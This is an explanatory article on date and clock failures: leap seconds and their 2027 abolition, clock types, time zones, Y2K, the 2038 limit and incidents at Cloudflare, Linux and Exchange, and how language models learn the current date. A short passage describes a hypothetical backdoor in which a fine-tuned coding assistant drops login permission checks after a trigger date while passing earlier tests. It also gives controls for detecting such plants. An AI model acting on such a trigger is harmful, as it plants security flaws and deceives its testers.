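# Date, clock and calendar failures in software and language models

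## How programs and language models get the date

Date, clock and calendar failures occur when a computer has the wrong time or mishandles the right time. The best-known case is the year 2000 problem, in which programs that stored the year as two digits could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Other failures involve leap days, changes to summer time, or counters that exceed their maximum value. A newer kind occurs in language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model works on text and has no clock, so unless that text contains the date, the model uses a date inferred from its training, which is often many months old.

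An ordinary program can at least read the time from the machine. That time depends on a chain of conventions and tables that starts with atomic clocks.

### Atomic time, UTC and the leap second

Since 1967 the second has been defined as the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation of the caesium-133 atom. International Atomic Time (TAI) is a continuous count of those seconds. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, calculates it from many clocks, so one faulty clock does little harm. Civil time uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), the assembly of states that directs the BIPM, defines UTC as having the same rate as TAI and differing from it only by a whole number of seconds (CGPM, 2018).

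The difference exists because the Earth's rotation does not keep exact time. Explaining Science's *The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (2026), an astronomy blogger's account for lay readers, puts the average solar day of the past 20 years at about 0.6 milliseconds over 24 hours, which adds up to a full second in roughly four and a half years. A leap second is a second added to civil time, or in principle removed, to keep it close to the Earth's rotation. The rule, as the CGPM (2022) restated it, calls for one whenever the gap between UTC and UT1, the time scale that follows the Earth's rotation, is likely to approach 0.9 seconds. According to ITU's *Coordinated Universal Time*, an overview from the UN agency for telecommunications, that tolerance dates from the 1970s and let people estimate the Earth's rotation angle from UTC.

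A leap second added to UTC falls at the end of 30 June or 31 December and is labelled 23:59:60. The latest one came at the end of 2016. It occurred at the same instant everywhere, so clocks in New York should have read 18:59:60 on 31 December and clocks in Beijing 07:59:60 on 1 January.

Leap seconds can't be computed in advance with a formula, as leap years can. They depend on measurements of the Earth's rotation, because earthquakes, melting glaciers and movements in the mantle all change its speed. The International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS) gives only about five months' notice of a leap second, so programs need a table that somebody keeps up to date. The 61-second minute that a leap second creates has also crashed systems at a number of data centres and websites.

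Operators devised their own ways to handle leap seconds. For the one in 2016, Google "smeared" the extra second over 20 hours, from 2 pm on 31 December to 10 am the next day (Greenwich time), by making each second on its clocks about 14 microseconds too long. This avoided a 61-second minute, which can crash programs. Around midnight, however, a smeared clock differs from an unsmeared one by about half a second, even though both are working correctly. The CGPM complained in 2022 that operators had adopted different methods without an agreed standard.

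Leap seconds are being phased out. In 2022 the conference decided to raise the 0.9-second limit by 2035. Its resolution noted that recent observations of the Earth's rotation pointed to a possible negative leap second, which would leave a minute with only 59 seconds. The Earth was turning unusually fast, and the average day from 2021 to 2025 was shorter than 24 hours. 罗 (2026), in the Chinese news agency report *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, counted 27 seconds added since 1972 and none removed, so software that handles a removed second has never been tested live. The minutes of the committee that prepares the conference's decisions, CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting*, give that risk as the reason for bringing the change forward to 20 May 2027, with a new limit of 3,600 seconds. The conference adopted the plan on 15 October 2026, as Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu à partir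 de 2027* (2026) reported. At the long-run slowing that Explaining Science cites, 1.8 milliseconds per day per century, the gap would take roughly a thousand years to reach an hour.

The IERS announced in *Bulletin C number 72* (2026) that there would be no leap second at the end of December 2026. The 2016 leap second is therefore almost certainly the last. UTC remains 37 seconds behind TAI, which is the 10-second difference it started with in 1972 plus the 27 leap seconds added since. Software that converts old timestamps precisely will still need the table of leap seconds.

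### Wall clocks, monotonic clocks and counters

Most computers have at least two clocks that programs can read. The wall clock gives the civil date and time, and an administrator or a synchronisation service can set it forwards or backwards. A monotonic clock never runs backwards, and programs use it to measure how long something took. A single reading means nothing on its own (the clock often counts from when the machine started), but the difference between two readings is the time that passed between them.

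Suppose a program reads the wall clock, sends a request and gets a reply 0.2 seconds later. Before the reply arrives, the synchronisation service finds the clock one second fast and sets it back. The program reads the clock again, subtracts the first reading and gets minus 0.8 seconds. A monotonic clock would have given 0.2. Some code handles a negative duration safely, but at the 2016 leap second one caused an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Programmers can also make the reverse mistake, because a monotonic clock cannot show whether a certificate has expired. Both clocks return plain numbers, and a programmer who picks the wrong one may see correct results for years.

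Computers usually store wall-clock time as a count from a fixed moment called an epoch. Unix and its descendants count seconds from the start of 1 January 1970, UTC. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to synchronise their clocks, counts from the start of 1900.

A counter with a fixed number of bits has a largest value. Many older systems keep Unix time in 32 bits, one of which holds the sign, so the maximum is

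$$2^{31} - 1 = 2{,}147{,}483{,}647 \text{ seconds},$$

and the count gets there at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later a typical counter wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which a program reads as a moment on 13 December 1901. This is a rollover: the point at which a time counter or date field exceeds its largest value and wraps round or fails. NTP's 32-bit seconds field has no sign bit and an earlier epoch, and it rolls over on 7 February 2036. A 64-bit count of seconds puts the problem off for longer than the universe has existed, but only where every file format, database column and old device along the way has changed too.

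Unix time treats every day as exactly 86,400 seconds long, so it has no separate number for a leap second, 23:59:60. Systems commonly repeat a value instead, and two events a full second apart can then have the same timestamp.

### The time zone database

People want local time, which governments set by law. Most software works it out using the time zone database, a public set of tables that volunteers maintain. Each entry has a name such as America/New_York and lists the region's offset from UTC, every recorded change to that offset and the rules for daylight saving time.

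Daylight saving rules skip one hour of local time and repeat another each year. In New York in 2026, clocks went from 02:00 to 03:00 on 8 March, so 02:30 that morning never happened. On 1 November they went back from 02:00 to 01:00, so 01:30 happened twice, at 05:30 and 06:30 UTC. A program that stores "1 November, 01:30" without a UTC offset cannot later determine which of the two times it was.

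Governments also change time zone rules, sometimes with only weeks' notice. A machine with last year's time zone tables will then show the wrong hour even if its UTC clock is perfect. Converting everything to UTC does not fully solve this. If a program stores a 9 am meeting next summer as a UTC time and the legislature then abolishes summer time, the stored time will no longer fall at 9 am local time.

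The database also carries a copy of the leap second table. Parenti (2026) submitted the update in *No leap second on 2026-12-31* on the day of the IERS bulletin. The update changed the file's date stamp, which is in NTP seconds, from 3976686858 (6 January 2026) to 3992312697 (6 July 2026). The file also has an expiry date, because an outdated table would otherwise look the same as a current one with no new leap seconds.

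### Why a language model has no clock

A language model is a large mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words, encoded as numbers), and its output is a probability for each possible next token. Other software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again. Training sets the function's internal numbers, which stay fixed in ordinary use. The calculation doesn't read the machine's clock, so the same model given the same tokens in March and in December produces the same probabilities, apart from rounding differences. Anything it produces about today's date must therefore come from training or from the input tokens.

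Training gives a language model only an imprecise idea of the current date. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Companies release models some time after the cutoff and keep them in service for longer still, so even a model that took its cutoff as the present would be behind. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) isolates this cue with simple prompts, including one that gives the month as May and the day as Sunday, then asks for the year. Every May has Sundays, so the year has to come from training.

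Services that need the right date usually write it into the input. The normal place is the system prompt, text placed before the user's message that the user usually does not see. Here is an invented one for a travel site:

> You are Marlow, the assistant of a travel booking site.
> Knowledge cutoff: June 2025
> Current date: 5 December 2026
> Reply in the customer's language. Never quote a fare you have not looked up.

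The prompt includes the cutoff line because a model has little evidence of its own cutoff, since most of what people write about a model appears after its training has ended. Given both the cutoff and the current date, the model can treat some 17 months of fares and visa rules as unknown. Without the date line, nothing in the prompt would rule out that it is still the summer of 2025.

The travel site's date line may have come from a chat template or a provider instead of the people who run the site. A chat template is code shipped with a model that arranges messages into the text the model reads, and it often adds a date. Some providers, the companies that run models for others, also add one. A date that a template or provider automatically writes into the system prompt is an injected date. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that the default templates of Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS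 insert the current date above the user's system prompt, where only someone who inspects the formatted text will notice it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that all six templates it examined insert a date. Five of them take it from the host machine's wall clock unless someone sets a different one, so the same conversation formatted on two days produces two different token sequences.

Small design choices in a chat template determine whether the prompt includes the date. The Granite and Mistral templates put the date in the default system message, so anyone who supplies their own system message removes it, probably without meaning to. SmolLM3's template omits its date block when the system message contains the text "/system_override".

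Inspecting the template does not always reveal whether a model is given the date. The default template for Qwen3, a Chinese model family, contains no date. Yet *Dating the Model* reports that Qwen3 gave the current date when called through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access. The reply described the answer as "based on your provided context", though the user had provided none. A model could hardly get the exact day from training, so some company along the route must have inserted it. The test does not show which company did so, or how many other routes also insert the date.

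Researchers are exposed to this too. *The Date You Didn't Set* screened 69 papers from major conferences in 2025 and 2026 that named Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 or GPT-OSS in the title or abstract. It kept 16 whose experiments used a model with a date-inserting template and for which there was evidence that the template was in use. The input to such an experiment can change overnight while the researchers believe it is fixed, and a change of date alone can alter a model's answers.

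An injected date also inherits the faults of ordinary clocks. If the host's wall clock is wrong, the model reads a wrong date stated as fact. If the host keeps UTC, then when a customer in Auckland writes at 9 a.m. on a Saturday in December, the assistant's prompt has Friday's date. If the template runs again for every request, the date at the top of a long conversation can change at midnight while everything below it stays the same.

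Tool results are another cue. A model that can run commands can print the machine's date, and one that can search the web or read email will come across timestamps. This works only if the model calls the tool, and an old web page can mislead it. Users also mention recent events. A remark that the world has just voted to drop the leap second places the conversation in or after October 2026, but a model whose training stopped in 2025 won't know about the vote. It has to infer from the remark that time has passed, or else conclude that the user is mistaken.

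### Three forms of date-conditioned behaviour

Date-conditioned behaviour is any difference in what a program or model does that results from a change of date alone. Much of it is intended. A payroll program, for example, is supposed to do something different on the last Friday of the month. In a language model, the term covers three things with different causes.

A language model can be sensitive to the date as a string of text, because every token in the input affects the calculation a little, whether or not it is relevant. For example, a model might solve a puzzle about crates of apples when the date line reads 3 March, fail when it reads 4 March and solve it again when it reads 5 March, even though the puzzle has nothing to do with time. An irrelevant serial number in the same position might have changed the answer too.

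Inference about the present is different because it depends on what the date means. Suppose a hypothetical model is asked whether a passport that expires in February 2026 is still good for travel. With a date line of 5 December 2026, it answers that the passport has expired. Without that line, it takes the year to be 2025 and wrongly answers that the passport is valid, using the same kind of reasoning from a worse premise.

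A planted trigger is a condition that someone deliberately builds or trains into a system to switch on hidden behaviour. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a coding assistant (trains it further on chosen examples) so that from 1 January 2027 it leaves the permission check out of any login code it writes. Until then, the assistant passes every test that uses the current date.

Some controls help to distinguish inference, string sensitivity and planted behaviour. Writing the same day as "2026-03-04" and "4 March 2026" should leave an inference unchanged, but string sensitivity may well produce a different answer. A shift that follows the calendar in a sensible direction points to inference, while an abrupt switch at one date to behaviour unrelated to the question is grounds for suspecting a plant. These tests are not decisive, because "planted" describes where a behaviour came from and the other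 two terms describe how it works. A planted trigger could itself rely on inference and respond to news headlines with no date line. Showing that a behaviour was planted requires evidence about how the system was made.

Seven kinds of evidence bear on these failures, and they differ a good deal in what they can support.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The steps by which one clock or date fault caused one failure | How common such faults are |
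| Surveys of date and time bugs | Which mistakes recur in the code under study | Bugs that nobody noticed or reported |
| Public errors by deployed models | That a model in real use got the date wrong | The error rate and, without the full prompt, the cause |
| Ability tests | How often a model answers set questions about dates and durations correctly | Whether it uses the skill when nobody asks |
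| Experiments on what models represent about the present | Which year a model's answers, verb tenses or internal activations point to | Whether that year affects its other behaviour |
| Experiments that change only the date | That the date causes a difference in output | Whether the string or its meaning is responsible, without further controls |
| Searches for date-triggered behaviour | That a trigger exists, if the search finds one | Whether one exists, if it does not |

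## Incident reports: clocks that jump, repeat or disagree

One of the best-documented leap second failures happened at Cloudflare just after midnight UTC on 1 January 2017. The company published the faulty code and a timeline, so readers can trace the fault from the clock to the failed web request.

### Cloudflare, 1 January 2017

Cloudflare runs part of the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. Its DNS program, RRDNS, usually has the address stored. When a customer has given only a second name for its server (a CNAME record), RRDNS has to get the address behind that name from another machine, called a resolver. Each data centre has several resolvers, and RRDNS times their replies and uses the faster ones more often.

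In *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, Graham-Cumming traces the outage to a subtraction in RRDNS. To time a reply, RRDNS read the wall clock when it sent the question and again when the answer came, then subtracted the first reading from the second. RRDNS is written in Go, which at the time offered no monotonic clock.

A 5-millisecond lookup, typical for these resolvers, could straddle the start of the leap second. The machine's clock keeps Unix time, so it counts 23:59:59 twice.

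| Event | UTC | Wall clock reading |
|---|---|---|
| RRDNS sends the question | 23:59:59.998 | 23:59:59.998 |
| The answer arrives | 23:59:60.003 | 23:59:59.003 |

The subtraction gives 59.003 − 59.998 = −0.995 seconds, where the right answer is 0.005.

RRDNS did not act on single measurements. It smoothed them into a running average for each resolver, and Graham-Cumming writes that it took a few negative readings to push an average below zero. How many depends on the weight of each new reading, which the post leaves out. A common choice in network software is one eighth. Starting from an average of 5 milliseconds, that gives

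$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 5 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times (-995) = -120 \text{ ms},$$

so a single bad reading would have been enough. RRDNS presumably averaged more slowly than that, or started from a higher average.

When RRDNS next chose a resolver, it passed the averaged times to rand.Int63n, a Go function that picks a random whole number from zero up to a limit. If the limit is negative, the function panics, which is Go's term for abandoning normal execution. RRDNS caught the panic and kept running, but some lookups failed. The clock error lasted only one second, but the negative average stayed in memory and could cause another panic each time RRDNS used it.

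The code already checked for a value of zero. According to The Register's *How the NYE leap second tripped up Cloudflare*, the engineers changed one character, turning the test from "equal to zero" into "equal to or less than zero". With this change, RRDNS discards what it has learned about resolver speeds and starts measuring again if time skips backwards.

The problem had reached engineers by 00:10, and they confirmed it at 00:34. They tried the fix on one machine at 00:55 and in one data centre at 01:03, then deployed it to the worst-hit data centre at 01:23 and began deploying it everywhere at 01:48. The impact ended at 06:45. At the peak, the problem affected about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare, and fewer than 1% of web requests returned an error. These shares were small because the bug occurred only when a customer had a CNAME record and lookups were in progress at a particular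 instant.

The recovery is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it looks, because the engineers restarted every RRDNS server as well as installing the fix. A restart alone would probably have cleared the negative averages, and by then the clocks had stopped jumping. The code is much better evidence, since anyone can confirm that rand.Int63n panics when given a negative number.

In *What's "right"?*, a message to the time zone database's mailing list, Cloudflare engineer Ladd (2020) credits the bug with prompting changes to Go's standard library. Since version 1.9, released in August 2017, Go's ordinary call for the current time has taken both a wall-clock reading and a monotonic reading, and subtraction uses the monotonic readings when both times have them. Cloudflare's original line would now give 5 milliseconds without modification. Ladd calls the old behaviour "a perpetual trap for the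 unwary". Part of the trap remains, because the monotonic reading is lost when a program saves a time to a file or sends it to another machine.

### The Linux kernel, 30 June 2012

Cloudflare's mistake was in its own program, but the leap second of June 2012 exposed a bug in the kernel (the core) of Linux, the operating system on a large share of the world's servers. Application code that had worked for years started using all the processor time it could get.

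The kernel lets a program sleep until a given wall-clock time. The part of the kernel that handles these alarms kept its own copy of the offset between the monotonic clock and the wall clock. The failure went like this:

1. At the leap second, the kernel set the wall clock back by one second but left the alarm code's copy of the offset unchanged. From then on, the alarm code ran one second ahead of the wall clock.
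2. Suppose the wall clock read 23:59:59.2 and a program asked to sleep until 23:59:59.7. By the alarm code's reckoning it was already 00:00:00.2, so the alarm went off immediately.
3. The program woke, checked the wall clock, found that it was still too early and asked to sleep again. The alarm went off immediately again.
4. The loop repeated as fast as the processor allowed, and it didn't stop when the leap second was over, because nothing had corrected the copy.

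An alarm set for ten seconds ahead went off only one second early. The damage came from programs that slept for less than a second at a time, as Java programs and MySQL databases often did. Administrators found that they could fix the problem by manually setting the clock to the time it already showed, which made the kernel refresh the alarm code's copy.

News reports most clearly link the 2012 leap second to failures at the discussion site Reddit and the Australian airline Qantas. China Science Daily, reporting on the 2026 vote, says the leap second crashed Reddit and disrupted Qantas's booking system, which left passengers stranded. The Independent's *Leap second to be finally scrapped after decades of disruption* also mentions the Reddit outage, as an example Meta engineers used when they argued for abolishing leap seconds in 2022. These are one-line mentions, published a decade or more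 after the event. They support the link to the leap second, but they don't trace the path from the kernel bug to a particular stalled program the way Cloudflare's post does for its own failure.

### Leap smearing and its cost

Google "smeared" the 2016 leap second by spreading it over 20 hours, so its machines' clocks did not repeat a second. Graham-Cumming told The Register that Cloudflare planned to smear future leap seconds too.

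The cost is that a smeared clock is deliberately wrong for most of a day. In Google's version, 72,000 seconds on the clock took 72,001 real seconds, so after *t* real seconds the clock had fallen behind by

$$\frac{t}{72{,}001} \text{ seconds}.$$

When the leap second began, ten hours into the smear, the smeared clock was half a second behind an unsmeared one. The unsmeared clock then inserted 23:59:60 while the smeared clock kept going, so one second later the smeared clock was half a second ahead. That lead shrank to zero by 10 the next morning.

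Suppose an unsmeared machine sends a message at 23:59:59.800, just before the leap second. The message reaches a smeared machine 10 milliseconds later, when that machine's clock reads 23:59:59.310, so it appears to arrive 0.49 seconds before it was sent. This is the same problem as Cloudflare's negative duration, but between two machines. A monotonic clock doesn't help here because each machine's monotonic clock counts from its own starting point.

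Two smeared clocks can also disagree. Google later proposed a 24-hour smear that runs from noon to noon. At 2 pm, a clock using it is 83 milliseconds behind, while a clock on the 20-hour schedule is just starting to slow down. Smearing works as long as every machine that exchanges timestamps does it the same way, but nobody can make other companies use the same method. In *Tik tock* (Almeida, 2026), Adam Dunford, who looks after the atomic clocks behind New Zealand's standard time, complains that there is no universally adopted way to insert a second in software.

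Most satellite navigation systems avoid leap seconds by keeping their own time scale, according to the slides *Report from the CCTF* (Dimarcq and Tavella, 2025). Russia's GLONASS is the exception. GPS time is now 18 seconds ahead of UTC. Telecoms and power companies that want uninterrupted time often use GPS time instead of UTC, and the committee that supervises the BIPM worried that UTC would lose its users if timekeepers allowed a negative leap second.

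### The negative leap second and the decision of 2026

At a negative leap second, clocks would go from 23:59:58 to 00:00:00. The 5-millisecond lookup would then seem to take 1.005 seconds. RRDNS wouldn't panic, but it would measure a good resolver as very slow. Short timeouts would expire at the jump, and the clock would skip the start time of a job set for 23:59:59.

BIPM's *Resolution 4*, the text of the 2022 decision to relax the leap second rule by 2035, asked for a new limit that would keep UTC continuous for at least a century. It left open how large the limit should be and whether to make the change before 2035.

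The timekeepers compared an allowed gap of about 100 seconds, which would last roughly a century, with one of an hour, which would last roughly a millennium. People already live with gaps of about an hour. Dimarcq and Tavella point out that wide time zones put legal time up to two hours away from solar time, and that summer time moves it by an hour overnight.

The date was harder because it depended on how likely a negative leap second was. Participants at a BIPM and IERS workshop in March 2025 estimated a 25–30% chance of one before 2035, and thought an ordinary, positive leap second slightly more likely. These estimates are uncertain, because each model covered only one or a few of the things that change the Earth's rotation, such as sea level, tides or the coupling between core and mantle. Earlier work that Dimarcq and Tavella cite ranges from a projection that UTC would need a negative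 leap second by 2029 to an argument that no reliable long-term prediction is possible. According to their slide, the gap between UT1 and UTC had been moving by about 200 milliseconds every three years. At that rate, it would change by some 600 to 700 milliseconds in ten years, still short of the 0.9-second limit. A negative leap second would probably have required the Earth to speed up further, or the IERS to act well before the limit.

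Despite the risk, some countries preferred to wait until 2035 so that they had time to update their systems. The code that radio stations use to broadcast the difference between UT1 and UTC cannot represent a value above one second, and a 2023 ITU conference allowed until 2040 to change it. At least one respondent to the timekeepers' consultation suggested that a negative leap second might cause no trouble, though Dimarcq and Tavella add that nobody felt completely comfortable about it. The hopeful view has some support, since an ordinary computer's clock can jump forward by a second whenever the synchronisation service corrects it, and most software copes. But those corrections happen on one machine at a time, while a leap second affects every machine at the same instant.

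The case for ending leap seconds early rested on how little anyone could check before a negative one. European measurement institutes reported no evidence that commercial equipment was fully ready. Their Asia-Pacific counterparts warned about cheap devices and anything more than ten years old. Dimarcq and Tavella say that comprehensive tests are impossible and that preparations would cost "hundreds of billions", but give no currency or calculation. Patrizia Tavella, who directs the BIPM's time department, told Scientific American's *International timekeepers to vote on changing the leap second* that users had rejected even a 10% risk. All of this is expert opinion about an event that has never occurred, but the opinion was fairly one-sided, and ending leap seconds early looked much less expensive than preparing for a negative one.

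The conference chose the earlier date, 20 May 2027, and the larger limit, one hour. Whitt (2026), in *No more leap seconds! Timekeeping is officially changing*, reports that the resolution cites the 30% risk by 2035. That risk is now almost gone, because the IERS has ruled out a leap second for December 2026 and the next usual date, the end of June 2027, falls after the new rule takes effect.

The change does hurt anyone who uses UTC as a stand-in for the Earth's rotation angle, because their error will grow. For a telescope, the error is up to 15 arcseconds for each second of difference between UTC and UT1. The IERS and NASA can estimate UT1 to about 10 microseconds, far better than the old rule guaranteed, but users must now fetch it from a separate service that somebody has to fund. Of the 11 countries that still run time-signal radio stations, five broadcast the difference, and only Russia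 plans to continue doing so.

### Missing hours, repeated hours and new time zones

Local time will keep jumping by an hour twice a year in much of the world. A lender in Berlin might run a job at 02:30 every night to add one day's interest to each loan. On a loan of €10,000 at 7.3% a year, that is €2 a night.

On 29 March 2026, German clocks went from 02:00 straight to 03:00. There was no 02:30, so a scheduler that only compares the local time with the job's time never started the 02:30 job, and the borrower paid €2 too little. On 25 October the clocks went back from 03:00 to 02:00, so 02:30 occurred twice, at 00:30 and 01:30 UTC. The same scheduler ran the job both times and charged the borrower €2 too much. The two errors cancel out for this borrower, but somebody who took out the loan in June would be overcharged €2.

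Some schedulers have special rules for these nights. The version of cron (the standard Unix scheduler) that comes with Debian Linux runs a skipped nightly job straight after the clocks go forward, and does not repeat one when they go back. That would prevent the Berlin lender's errors, but only until someone moved the job to a scheduler with different rules. Running the job at 01:30 UTC avoids both the skipped run and the repeated one, though the start time in Berlin then shifts by an hour when the clocks change. A more reliable design records the last date for which the job has charged interest. A second run on 25 October then charges nothing, and a run after a missed night charges for two days. Programmers can test both nights with a simulated clock.

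Neither repair helps when the time zone rules change. In March 2025 Chile's government decided that the southern region of Aysén would stay on summer time all year. The rest of the country, except neighbouring Magallanes, was due to put its clocks back at midnight on 5 April. The volunteers who maintain the time zone database published a new entry, America/Coyhaique, on 22 March, which left two weeks for the update to reach operating systems, phone makers and programming languages.

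Even a fully updated machine could still show the wrong time. Computers in Aysén had until then used the America/Santiago entry, which still correctly described Santiago, so somebody had to switch each machine to the new name. A machine that nobody switched would have been an hour slow from 6 April until early September, when Santiago returned to summer time and the two regions' clocks matched again. The error would have come back the following April.

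In February 2007, a group of American F-22 fighters was flying from Hawaii to Okinawa on the type's first overseas deployment. Crossing the 180th meridian, which the international date line follows in that part of the Pacific, caused their navigation and parts of their communications and fuel systems to fail. The pilots could not restart the systems and followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. A software fix came within days.

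The failure at the International Date Line may not have been a date bug, although it is usually classed as one. Longitude also changes there, from 180° west to 180° east, and a program that mishandled the change of sign would fail at the same place even if it handled dates correctly. The best-known account came from a retired general on television, and no public account includes the code.

### Cause and frequency

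The F-22 account shows only where the failure happened and roughly what stopped working. Cloudflare's post includes the faulty lines of code and explains the failure in enough detail to predict when it should begin and which customers it should affect, and both predictions match what happened. A report this detailed can establish the cause of a single failure about as firmly as is possible in software engineering, although its writers work for the company at fault and choose what to publish.

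No collection of such reports gives a failure rate. Leap second coverage shows why, because it repeats the same few cases. Meta's engineers cited the 2012 failure at Reddit and the 2017 failure at Cloudflare. Scientific American lists Reddit, Cloudflare, Meta and some grounded planes, and China Science Daily lists Reddit and Qantas. Someone who read all three could easily think there had been a dozen disasters. Cloudflare's 0.2% isn't a general failure rate either, since it measures the share of one company's traffic that one bug affected at its peak.

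To calculate a failure rate for an event such as the 2016 leap second, we would need to know how many systems went through it and how many failed, including those whose owners never noticed. Nobody has collected those figures. Large public services also have reasons to explain their failures publicly that smaller operators lack. If the Berlin lender's job ran twice on a Sunday morning in October, somebody probably corrected the accounts on Monday without publishing a report.

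## Incident reports: year rollovers, leap days and expiry dates

The Berlin lender's scheduler fails when local time jumps. Other programs fail because they cannot handle a particular date, even when time runs normally and the clock is right. The most expensive case is the year 2000 problem. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of repairs at 300 to 600 billion dollars.

### Two-digit years and the year 2000 problem

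Early programmers stored the year as two digits because space was scarce. A punched card held only 80 characters. Later programs had to read the same files, so they kept the format. Subtracting two-digit years works as long as both fall in the same century. For somebody born in 1935, a program calculates an age of 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999. In 2000, it calculates 00 − 35 = −35.

A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, used a program to estimate the chance that a pregnant woman's baby had Down's syndrome, and that chance depends heavily on the mother's age. From January 2000 the program got ages wrong. It gave 154 women incorrect results before anyone noticed in May, and some of the women it had classed as low-risk were carrying babies with Down's syndrome.

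Programmers had two main ways to repair two-digit years. They could expand the year to four digits, which meant changing every file that contained it and every program that read those files. Or they could leave the data alone and change how the program interpreted them, a method called windowing. The programmer picks a pivot, *p*, and the program converts a two-digit year *y* as follows:

$$\text{year} = \begin{cases} 2000 + y & \text{if } y < p \\ 1900 + y & \text{if } y \ge p \end{cases}$$

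With a pivot of 20, the program reads 19 as 2019 and 20 as 1920, so the old fault returns on 1 January 2020. A pivot of 50 postpones it to 2050, but the program then reads a birth year of 1949, stored as 49, as 2049. No pivot works for records that span more than a century, as pension records can.

Some programs did fail in 2020. Splunk, which searches computer logs, had warned its customers in late 2019 that unpatched copies would stop recognising two-digit years on 1 January. Its pattern for these years accepted only numbers beginning with 9, 0 or 1, which covers 1990 to 2019. The same file had a similar limit for Unix time, which unpatched copies would reach at 1,600,000,000 seconds, on 13 September 2020. Splunk dates from 2003, so its developers had built this kind of window into new software rather than inheriting it from a 1990s repair. For most of the other failures that January, the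 operators published too little to show whether windowing was responsible.

Very little went seriously wrong in January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were worth the money. Sceptics point to countries such as Italy and Russia, which started late, spent much less and had few failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that organisations could have fixed many of their less critical systems only if they failed. Defenders reply that, in testing, engineers found faults that would have stopped payrolls and bank systems. They add that the late starters relied less on computers, and that much of their software came from suppliers who had already repaired it for other customers.

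Both sides may be right about different systems. An organisation could run its unrepaired payroll program on a test machine with the clock set to 2000, and if the program crashed, the repair was necessary. Nobody can run that test on a whole economy, and comparing countries is a poor substitute because those that spent little benefited from repairs that others had paid for. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the money went on faults that would have been cheap to fix after they appeared. Repairs also carried risks. A faulty year 2000 patch disrupted the processing of images from US spy satellites for several days.

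### Microsoft Exchange, 1 January 2022

A date can also be too large for the variable that stores it. Microsoft Exchange, a mail system that many organisations run on their own servers, scans messages for malware with an engine that regularly downloads updates. Each update is numbered with two digits each for the year, month and day, followed by four that distinguish updates from the same day.

The first update of 2022 was therefore numbered 2201010001. The engine failed to load because it could not convert that number to a "long", according to the error reproduced in Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022). On Windows, a long is a signed 32-bit integer with a maximum of 2,147,483,647, the same as 32-bit Unix time.

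| Update number | Date it appears to contain | Maximum minus update number |
|---|---|---|
| 2112310001 | 31 December 2021 | 35,173,646 |
| 2201010001 | 1 January 2022 | −53,526,354 |
| 2112330001 | 33 December 2021 | 35,153,646 |

The numbers became too large to fit at the start of 2022. Commercial Integrator (2022) gives the same explanation, citing the news site BleepingComputer. An unsigned 32-bit integer, which has no sign bit, would have worked until the end of 2042.

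The failed conversion crashed the scanning engine, and messages piled up in queues because Exchange would not deliver them unscanned. The update triggered the crash when it arrived, whatever the server's own clock showed. One administrator who commented on Microsoft's post reported an update numbered 2201010004, timestamped 8:03 pm on 31 December in a time zone five hours behind UTC, and another saw the errors on the same date. Servers that downloaded no updates were unaffected.

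Microsoft's fix, released the same day, was an update numbered 2112330001. The number does not correspond to a real date, but it fits in 32 bits and is higher than any genuine number from 2021, so later updates could continue from there. Administrators had to install the update on every affected server, either with a script or by stopping the services, deleting the old engine and downloading a new one. One administrator wrote that staff had come back from holiday to find no email since 1 January.

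### The 2038 limit

In 32 bits, Unix time runs out in January 2038. Dividing its maximum by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives the exact moment:

$$2{,}147{,}483{,}647 = 24{,}855 \times 86{,}400 + 11{,}647$$

The 68 years from 1970 to 2037 include 17 leap days, so they last 68 × 365 + 17 = 24,837 days. Another 18 days lead to 19 January 2038, and the remaining 11,647 seconds are 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds.

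Programs that calculate future dates can fail years before 32-bit time runs out in January 2038. AOLserver, a web server, let administrators set a timeout on database requests, and some chose a billion seconds (about 32 years) to mean "never". At 01:27:28 UTC on 13 May 2006, the current time plus a billion seconds passed the 32-bit limit, and those servers began to crash. A lender whose software stored the date of the last payment on a 30-year mortgage in this format would have reached the limit in 2008.

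For new software, the move to 64-bit time is well advanced. Linux on 64-bit machines has used 64-bit times from the start. On 32-bit machines, the kernel added support for them in version 5.6 in 2020, and glibc, the standard library that most Linux programs use, added it in 2021. Programs on those machines still have to be recompiled to use 64-bit times. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, found the affected data type in more than 6,000 of its packages. Its August 2025 release moved 32-bit ARM machines to 64-bit time but kept 32-bit time on 32-bit PCs so that old programs would keep working.

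Stored data can hit the 2038 limit even on a 64-bit machine. In MySQL 8.4, which Oracle plans to support until 2032, the TIMESTAMP column type still cannot hold dates past that limit. The risk is hardest to estimate for equipment already in use, such as lift controllers, meters and routers. Some of it will run for decades without an update, and nobody has a count of how much of it keeps time in 32 bits.

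### GPS week numbers

GPS has a smaller counter that has already rolled over twice. Each satellite broadcasts the time as a week number and the time elapsed within that week. The original signal gives the week number only 10 bits, so it runs from 0 to 1,023 and then returns to 0. A full cycle lasts 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. The count began on 6 January 1980 and rolled over on 22 August 1999 and 7 April 2019. The next rollover is on 21 November 2038, ten months after the Unix rollover.

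A receiver that mishandles the rollover usually still finds its position, because that calculation depends on the time within the week, but its date is wrong by exactly 1,024 weeks. Equipment that uses GPS as a clock is affected most.

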